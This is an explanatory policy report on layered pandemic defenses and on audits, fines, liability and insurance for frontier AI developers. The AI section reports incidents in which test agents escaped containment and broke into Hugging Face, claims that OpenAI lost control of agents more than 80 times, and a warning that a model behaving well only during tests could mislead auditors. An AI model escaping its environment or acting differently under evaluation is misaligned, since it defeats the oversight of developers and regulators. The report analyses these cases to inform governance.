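The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, also collects nasal swabs from arriving international passengers who volunteer, and samples aircraft wastewater. CDC (2026) says more than a million people have taken part since 2021 and over 2,600 aircraft samples have been analysed. The CDC published the first two sequences of a new influenza strain, H3N2 subclade K, seven days before anyone else. That lead reflects how quickly laboratories share data, and the strain may have been spreading for much longer than a week.

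Swabs may give an earlier warning than sewage. *Simulating Approaches to Metagenomic Pandemic Identification*, a Nucleic Acid Observatory simulation, found that sequencing swabs was about twice as sensitive as sequencing wastewater for a virus shed like the COVID-19 virus. A swab programme might happen to test one of the first people infected, whereas the same person's virus would be heavily diluted in a city's sewage. But airport swabs are little help if the outbreak starts inside the country. Some airport programmes also do not routinely pass their results to the nearest city, according to Adalja and colleagues.

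BioWatch, the US system for detecting airborne biological attacks, has about 600 collectors and tests only for known agents. It takes 12 to 36 hours to establish whether there is a threat. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues note that it played no part in detecting COVID-19, which it was not designed to find.

### Respirators and masks

*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) warns that progress in biology may lower the barriers to an attack, and examines physical ways to protect civilians. Filters are attractive because they can work before anyone has identified the pathogen. In laboratory tests, the material of an N95 respirator must stop at least 95% of particles of the size that is hardest to catch. In use, air leaks around respirators that fit poorly, and people take them off to eat, talk or sleep. Even with a perfect fit, someone who wears a 95%-efficient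 respirator for half of their exposure avoids only 47.5% of the particles.

Field trials have found much smaller effects than the laboratory figure might suggest. Loeb and colleagues (2022) assigned about 1,000 health workers in four countries to wear either medical masks or fitted N95s when caring for patients with COVID-19. About 10.5% of the medical mask group and 9.3% of the N95 group caught it, a difference small enough to be chance. Some probably caught it at home or in the community, where neither group had to wear the assigned mask, so the trial is weak evidence of how well an N95 protects someone who wears it at every exposure.

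Low compliance limits how much any mask can protect a population. In a trial of about 340,000 adults in rural Bangladesh, free masks, advice and reminders raised proper mask-wearing from 13% to 42%, and confirmed symptomatic infections fell by about 9% (Abaluck et al., 2022). Most people still did not wear a mask properly, so the trial measured the effect of promoting masks more than the effect of wearing them.

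In the COVID-19 pandemic, masks ran short before compliance with mask-wearing became a problem. In March 2020, US health officials said that the national stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion respirators that a severe pandemic would require in a year. China made about half of the world's masks and at first needed them itself. Reusable rubber respirators would ease shortages because each can last for months with new filters, but governments would have to buy and distribute them before an outbreak.

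### Cleaner indoor air

Ventilation, filters and germicidal ultraviolet light remove or disable airborne pathogens. Engineers measure the effect in air changes per hour. In a well-mixed room, the concentration of a pathogen is inversely proportional to the removal rate, so going from two to six air changes per hour cuts it by two-thirds, ignoring pathogens that settle or die on their own. Cleaner air protects someone across the room better than someone face to face with the infected person.

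Ultraviolet light disinfects air very well in laboratories. Eadie and colleagues (2022) continuously released bacteria into a room-sized chamber, and lamps using far-UVC, a wavelength that hardly penetrates skin, reduced the living bacteria in the air by 98%. In a hospital in Lima, Escombe and colleagues (2009) piped air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs. About 35% of the animals became infected when the ward's air was untreated, compared with 9.5% when ultraviolet lamps near the ceiling were on. The study used air from a ward with real patients, but the guinea pigs' only exposure was to that air.

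The results are weaker when people move around. A randomised trial in four Australian care homes (Shoubridge et al., 2025) found about 9% fewer respiratory infections with ultraviolet lamps, a difference that could again be due to chance. Lamps also only reduce infections in the places that have them. If half of all infections happen in public buildings and cleaner air prevents two-thirds of those, total transmission falls by a third, and a case that would have infected three people infects two. This would help alongside other measures but would not stop the outbreak alone. Far-UVC also produces some ozone, so it works best with ventilation.

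### Tests and drugs

With tests, people know when to isolate and doctors know whom to treat. The United States and South Korea both detected their first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020, and their laboratories had the same technology. South Korea already had rules for authorising tests in an emergency, and its public and private laboratories were soon running about 20,000 a day. It contained its first outbreak without a national lockdown. In the United States, regulators barred other laboratories from using their own tests without authorisation until late February, while CDC's test gave invalid results because of a manufacturing fault. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call this reliance on one test a single point of failure.

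Existing drugs can help before anyone has developed a new one. Britain's RECOVERY trial began enrolling hospital patients in March 2020, and by June it showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The steroid calms the patient's immune reaction and does not attack the virus, so it might also help against other infections that cause the same reaction. The antiviral Paxlovid came much later, and in its main trial it cut hospital admissions and deaths by 89% among unvaccinated people at high risk who started treatment within three days of their first symptoms. Starting that early requires a quick test as well as the drug.

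Drugs that target one part of a virus can stop working when that part changes. During COVID-19, officials used sewage data to send antibody treatments to places where they still worked against the local variants. By early 2023, new variants were resistant to all the antibody treatments that American regulators had authorised against the virus.

### A vaccine in 100 days

In 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, proposed having a vaccine ready for emergency authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. The G7 governments supported the goal. Vaccinating the public would take longer.

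Britain approved the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, the first COVID-19 vaccine authorised on the basis of a large trial, 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published. The first volunteer had received Moderna's vaccine after little more than two months, so most of the time went on trials and manufacturing. CEPI wants to shorten this by preparing prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses and arranging trials and factories in advance. In 2025, such preparation let Uganda start a vaccine trial four days after declaring an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, because doses of a candidate already existed. The outbreak was too small to show much about whether the vaccine protected people.

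Barnsley and colleagues (2024) used a model to estimate that meeting the 100-day goal would have prevented about 8.3 million deaths from COVID-19. Against a faster outbreak, the vaccine would depend on the other layers of defense to slow the spread. If infections doubled every three days, they would double 33 times in 100 days, enough in theory to turn one infection into more than eight billion. If respirators, cleaner air and isolation stretched the doubling time to 30 days, infections would grow only about tenfold over the same period, for example from 0.1% of the population to 1%.

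### Does biology favour the attacker?

An August 2025 RAND analysis by Casey Aveggio and colleagues concluded that biological attackers have an advantage over defenders. According to the summary in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (Turner, 2025), four of the analysis's five comparisons favour attack. Pathogens spread faster than anyone can produce a vaccine, and defence costs far more than attack. An attacker needs only one pathogen, while defenders have to prepare for more than 1,500 known ones and any engineered variants. Attackers can also fail and try again, while one failure of defence could be catastrophic. Defenders have more money, better laboratories and open science on their side, but that advantage may shrink as tools become cheaper.

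The number of possible pathogens matters a great deal for vaccines but hardly at all for air filters, so the balance depends partly on which defences a country buys. The comparison of failures is also too stark. A defence that lets an outbreak start but ends it after 1,000 cases has still prevented most of the harm, and an attacker who tries repeatedly may leave a record of suspicious orders. The comparison of speed is the hardest to answer, because every layer of defence except equipment already in place has to catch up with a growing outbreak.

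Sherwood-Randall and colleagues agree that attackers have the advantage, and they argue that threats of punishment work poorly when nobody can quickly prove who released a pathogen. They therefore propose "deterrence by resilience", which means making attacks less attractive by limiting the damage and recovering quickly. This is close to the older idea of deterrence by denial, which they define as keeping an adversary from obtaining a weapon or achieving its aims. Deterrence by resilience should work best on a government that wants a military or political advantage. It may do little to deter someone who wants to kill as many people as possible, or who would consider a few hundred deaths a success. Deterrence is also difficult to verify, since an attack that nobody attempts leaves no record. The preparations would be worthwhile even if they deterred no one, because they also reduce the harm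 from natural outbreaks and accidents.

A bioengineering researcher writing for War on the Rocks thinks the near-term danger from AI is less novel than many people fear, because current tools can modify existing viruses but cannot invent entirely new ones. The researcher therefore calls the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses the "cornerstone" of defence. If that is right, preparing for influenza and coronaviruses covers most of the near-term risk. But the researcher also says AI can help people alter a known virus so that existing drugs no longer work, in which case stockpiled drugs would protect people less than the argument suggests. Respirators and clean air would work as well as before. The argument also depends on design tools staying as limited as they are now, and the researcher expects them to improve.

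### What operates and what remains a proposal

CDC's wastewater network covers more than 1,300 treatment plants serving 147 million people, about 43% of Americans, and tests mainly for known viruses. It was still producing data in late November 2026. The Australian Centre for Disease Control's *National Wastewater Surveillance Program* (2026) tests sewage from selected sites for diseases such as COVID-19 and influenza. Untargeted sequencing is done on a much smaller scale, and Adalja and colleagues say the search for engineered threats is mostly privately funded research.

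American funding for genetic surveillance of diseases has been shrinking. CDC spent about $360 million a year on it from 2020 to 2025, mostly from emergency money. CDC received $155 million for 2026, and the president requested $70 million for the budget year that began in October. The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026) reported in June that scientific and health organisations were asking Congress to give the wastewater network a permanent place in CDC's budget.

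The wastewater surveillance network previously cost about $1 per American per year. *The Case for Sustaining Wastewater Surveillance Capabilities in the U.S.* (Nascimento de Lima, Williams and colleagues, 2025) estimates that such a network could bring net benefits of nearly $1,500 per person in the first year of a pandemic like COVID-19. If such a pandemic had a 1% chance of starting each year, the expected benefit would be about $15 per person annually. The estimate comes from a model, and the benefits depend on governments acting on the warning. Truthout's *CDC Maps Are Downplaying the Current Surge in COVID-19 Infections*, an opinion piece, complains that CDC raised its threshold for "high" viral activity by more than 75% between 2024 and 2026. CDC has given technical reasons for the change, but a higher threshold delays any response that officials have tied to the "high" label.

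Many of the other measures are still only recommendations. Harvard's report recommends nationwide untargeted sequencing, a trust fund for early warning, and investment in protective equipment, tests and prototype vaccines. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls for AI tools to spot unusual disease patterns and speed up the design of drugs and vaccines. Meanwhile, in August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. mRNA is the technology behind the fastest COVID-19 vaccines.

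### The five questions

1. Which step does it block? If the initial harm is the first infection, all these measures are remedies, though a respirator is a defence for the person wearing it. Any deterrent effect would be avoidance. Surveillance does not count as a separate layer unless someone responds to it.

2. Whom does it stop? These measures limit the damage whoever caused the outbreak, including hostile governments and careless laboratories, which DNA screening hardly affects. They are much less useful against a toxin or a pathogen that does not spread between people.

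3. What failure does it share with other layers? Masks, tests, isolation and vaccines all depend on public cooperation, so a loss of trust weakens them together. Shortages can hit several at once if the supplies come from the same few countries. An altered virus could escape PCR tests, drugs and vaccines, but not a good filter.

4. How fast does it act? Respirators and air cleaning work at once if people already have them. Sewage tests have given about a week's warning in practice, and slow laboratory work can use up much of it. A vaccine would take 100 days at best, plus the time to manufacture and distribute it.

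5. How has anyone tested it, and at what cost? COVID-19 and measles have tested surveillance, drugs and vaccines in the field, while the best results for ultraviolet light come from laboratories and animals. Officials could add a harmless genetic marker to sewage without telling the laboratories, then time the response. The costs include stockpiles that may expire unused and some loss of privacy, because untargeted sequencing also picks up human DNA. Adalja and colleagues want explicit federal rules on how long programmes keep such data and who oversees them.

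## Audits, fines and insurance for AI developers

A pandemic that began with a misused AI model could do more damage than the model's developer could pay for. Governments therefore want to change how developers behave before harm occurs, by having outsiders inspect them, threatening fines and making them bear more of the cost of harm. These measures work only if they lead developers to run their own safeguards better, whereas a bank's payment check can stop an attacker directly.

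### The yearly audit in Illinois

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of leading AI developers. Its law, SB 315, passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits only of "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue would not need an audit, however capable its model.

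From January 2028 each large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, protects model weights from theft and controls models that only its own staff use. Every year an outside auditor must check whether the company has complied, and whether the senior people responsible have enough authority.

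The audit mainly tests whether a company follows its own plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass. An audit could still have been useful before the break-in at Hugging Face, because the auditor could have compared OpenAI's rules for containing test models with what its staff did. But a yearly audit might have come months too late.

The auditor needs people with technical expertise in the safety of such models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents, but may insist that the auditor read them on site and take no copies.

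The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Under the law, the state's attorney general is also entitled only to a redacted copy, so officials may have to go to court to see the evidence behind an unfavorable finding.

A bad audit carries no automatic penalty, but the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Suppose a proper risk test costs $10 million, and a company that skips it has a 30% chance of losing in court. The expected fine for a first violation is at most $300,000, so the fine alone would not persuade the company to run the test. Bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent, especially for a company that sells to banks and governments.

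### Do audits improve safety?

Good inspections can reduce harm. Californian workplaces that the state's safety agency picked at random for inspection had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury claim costs than similar workplaces it did not pick, with no detectable job losses (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012). However, those inspectors worked for the state, and the workplaces did not choose them.

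An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat is closer to the Illinois arrangement. Industrial plants there hired and paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, when about 59% did. For about half of 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. The auditors became 80% less likely to wrongly pass a plant, and the plants cut their pollution.

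SB 315 includes none of these changes. The experiment introduced them all at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Repeat measurements would be the easiest to add. Illinois could pay a second team to re-examine a few randomly chosen parts of each audit.

The best-known failure in financial auditing is Enron. The energy company paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for services other than the audit. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt until shortly before the company collapsed in 2001. Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect auditors. It is unclear whether Illinois's ban on financial interests would stop an AI developer's auditor from also selling it advice.

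Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors whom the American board could inspect with those whose governments kept its inspectors out. Auditors the board could inspect warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Countries differ in other ways too, so this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment.

AI auditors also lack agreed measurements like those inspectors use for chimney smoke. For example, no standard test shows that a model will stay inside its test environment. Certificates based on poor tests can mislead people. In August 2012 a clothing factory in Karachi received an international certificate for its working conditions, and weeks later a fire there killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped behind locked exits.

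### California, the EU and the White House

| | Illinois: SB 315 | California: SB 813 and AB 1405 | EU: AI Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | Yes, with audits from 2028 | Assessment under SB 813 is voluntary | Yes, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 | No |
| Who inspects? | An auditor the developer hires | Organisations the state approves | The European Commission or experts it appoints | An outside auditor or evaluator |
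| What can follow a failure? | A published report; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Depends on other laws | Orders to reduce a risk, market restrictions, fines | The company's board should see that someone fixes it |

CIO Dive reports that California's governor signed two bills on AI auditing in 2026. SB 813 lets the state approve organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors with rules on independence and integrity. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney. State approval solves part of the Gujarat problem, because a developer cannot simply create a friendly assessor. But assessment is voluntary, so the developers that most need it can decline.

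The EU has much greater powers. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able since 2 August to test a model, restrict access to it, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, 200 times Illinois's highest fine for a single repeat violation. The EU AI Act also allows fines of up to 7% of turnover for breaking its ban on tools that make intimate images without consent.

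On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of safeguards: controls on the models, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. The accord does not specify a common auditor or test method, and leaves the companies to develop standards together.

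A chemical engineer would hesitate to count these as four independent layers, because the company designs the controls, staffs the team, hires the auditor and appoints the committee. Managers who put speed first could weaken all of them.

### Enforcement so far

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 August 2026 | The EU's AI Office sends its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models |
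| By the end of September | California opens a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and subpoenas OpenAI |
| October | The AI Office asks OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins by their agents |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the August date, and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes the Californian steps. The European Commission may take the next step. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect it to open proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January, but the Commission confirms only that it has requested information. None of these steps has yet led to a fine.

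California's suit against OpenAI relies on unfair competition and public nuisance laws much older than today's AI. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and broke its own policies. It also claims OpenAI admitted that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer has found, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

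California wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and take profits the company made from risky practices. It also seeks $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The penalty would total $200,000 if a court counted each of 80 losses of control as a violation, or $2.5 billion if it instead counted each of a million misled customers.

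The dispute also shows why investigators need access to original records. The complaint says OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state. The two sides also seem to differ on how OpenAI learned that it had lost control. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it found out from Hugging Face, while OpenAI's technical report describes an alert from its own monitoring.

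In Europe, people disagree about whether the AI Act covers models that are not yet on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an EU official who says the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but will if a model escapes and affects the EU market. A developer could challenge that reading in court. SB 315 avoids the problem by explicitly covering models that a company uses internally.

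Regulators with clear powers can still take years to impose a penalty. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for large online platforms, the European Commission has reached 20 preliminary findings of a violation since 2023 but fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. The Commission says that its decisions must hold up in court and that improving services matters more to it than imposing fines. It recently closed one case after Meta promised changes.

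### When a company cannot pay for the harm

Lawsuits by victims can also make developers more careful, much as Britain's reimbursement rule gave banks a reason to prevent fraud by making them reimburse victims. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. For products sold after 9 December 2026, an injured person must show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but does not have to show that the developer was careless.

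This works reasonably well as long as the company can pay. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 million a year. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem.

Suppose the developer could halve the risk by spending $20 million a year. That would save the public an expected $500 million but the company only $5 million, so an owner who cared only about money would refuse. Today's leading developers are worth far more than $10 billion, which narrows the gap. But even a company worth $500 billion would face at most half of the cost, and its shares would probably lose much of their value after the disaster.

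Victims may also be unable to prove which model an attacker used, particularly if he ran an open-weight copy at home. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay before a disaster, while they still have the money. When a model causes a small harm that could easily have been a disaster, courts would add punitive damages for the larger risk. However, a judge or jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

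### Compulsory insurance or a shared fund

A government could require the developer in the example to insure itself for $100 billion. Before the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be 0.1% of that, or $100 million a year. If the $20 million measure halved the risk, it would also halve the premium, and the developer would save money by adopting it. This works only if the insurer can tell a safe developer from a careless one, because if every developer pays the same premium, insurance removes a reason to be careful.

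Insurance for the full $1 trillion is unrealistic. The broker Aon estimated that all the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had about $735 billion in capital in mid-2025, and they also need that money to cover hurricanes and earthquakes.

Developers could instead agree to share one another's losses. Suppose ten companies like the one above each promise to pay $5 billion if another member causes a disaster. Victims could then collect $55 billion instead of $10 billion. The company at fault still loses everything it has, so each member's expected loss from its own accidents stays at $10 million a year. Each member also expects to lose $45 million a year because of the other nine, which gives it a strong reason to watch its rivals. But the agreement will improve safety only if members can inspect or expel a careless company.

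### The nuclear precedent

The United States has a shared accident fund for nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its later amendments, the operator of a large nuclear plant must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large reactors share the excess, up to about $166 million per reactor, paid over several years. With about 95 reactors, the total is roughly $16 billion. If the excess is larger than that, the operators owe nothing more, and Congress decides what to do.

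The accident at Three Mile Island cost the insurers only about $71 million. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima accident at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion, or some 12 times the American fund. Japanese law set no limit on the operator's liability, but the operator could not pay, so the state rescued it and took control.

Critics call the American liability limit a subsidy because the public bears the risk of damage above it. The value of this subsidy is hard to estimate. Dubin and Rothwell (1990) put it at more than $20 million per reactor per year, while the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 in 2008.

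Shared risk encouraged nuclear operators to monitor one another. After the Three Mile Island accident, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants. An insurer owned by the operators uses the institute's ratings to set premiums. American plants became more reliable after the institute was founded, but government regulation also tightened, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the institute.

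The scheme would be harder to copy for AI. The insurance is easy to enforce for nuclear plants because they cannot operate without a government licence, and the United States has no such licence for AI models. The nearest equivalent in Illinois is a disclosure statement that, from January 2027, large developers must file before operating there, but the fine for not filing is only $1,000 a day. Unlike a reactor, which stays in one place, a published model can also cause harm anywhere for years after its developer has gone bankrupt.

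### What insurers exclude and offer

Insurers have been limiting their coverage of AI risks. Since January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general business liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG and Great American had also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion.

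Insurers mainly fear a common-cause failure. An insurer can survive one expensive claim, but if thousands of its customers use the same model, one fault could produce thousands of claims at once.

Some insurers sell cover for narrower risks. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI tool makes costly mistakes. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, audits AI agents against its own standard before it arranges cover. These products suit a company whose chatbot might misquote a price far better than a developer whose model might help start a pandemic. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, which would pay for 0.03% of a $1 trillion loss, though one of the newspaper's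 sources disputed the $300 million figure.

### Cost, secrets and conflicting state rules

Cost is a weak objection to the audits, because SB 315 requires them only of companies with revenue above $500 million. Even a $5 million audit would cost the smallest of these companies less than 1% of its revenue. Smaller companies that train models above the law's computing threshold must still publish basic facts about each new model they release, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but these duties should cost much less than an audit. A shortage of auditors may be harder to solve. Few people outside the developers understand these models well, and many of those who do have worked for a developer or hope to.

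Developers also worry that audits will expose trade secrets or help thieves steal model weights. Lawmakers added rules to protect confidential information after Anthropic and others raised concerns, the Daily Herald reports. OpenAI's experience suggests the problem is manageable, since outsiders spent six days at the company after the July attack and reported few important redactions. But these protections let developers hide more, and the public may learn little from a heavily redacted audit.

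The third complaint is that companies will have to follow different rules in every state. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, warn of an "emerging patchwork" and note that the Trump administration strongly opposes such state laws. Illinois and New York require companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California allows longer. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, considers the three laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice. A company can meet both deadlines by following the shorter one, and so far only Illinois requires an audit.

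Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so leaving them would be expensive. SB 315 would also let developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead, if that rule requires independent audits. The White House accord would probably not qualify. The complaint will become stronger if more states add audits with different tests.

### The five questions

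1. Which step does it block? Audits, fines and liability are avoidance, because they give a developer reasons to prevent harmful uses and accidents. They act through the developer's own safeguards, so they do not count as separate layers. An insurance payment helps victims recover, but it does not stop the damage from spreading.

2. Whom does it stop? The measures work best on large companies with revenue, a reputation and assets that a court can reach. They have little hold over a new company with nothing to lose, a foreign developer that sells nothing in the places concerned or a criminal with a downloaded model.

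3. What failure does it share with other layers? Auditors, regulators and insurers may all rely on records that the developer selects. If they also use the same few tests, a model that behaves well only during those tests could mislead all of them.

4. How fast does it act? California sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and a judgment could take years. Illinois's audit duty starts almost 18 months after the governor signed the law. An insurer could raise a premium or refuse to renew a policy within a year, sooner than most courts would decide a case.

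5. How has anyone tested it, and at what cost? The best evidence comes from factories, where pollution and injuries are common enough to count. Disasters caused by AI are too rare for that, so Illinois could test its auditors by asking developers to plant known faults in their records and seeing who finds them. The costs include auditors' fees, premiums and staff time, and perhaps a false sense of safety when a company passes a weak audit.
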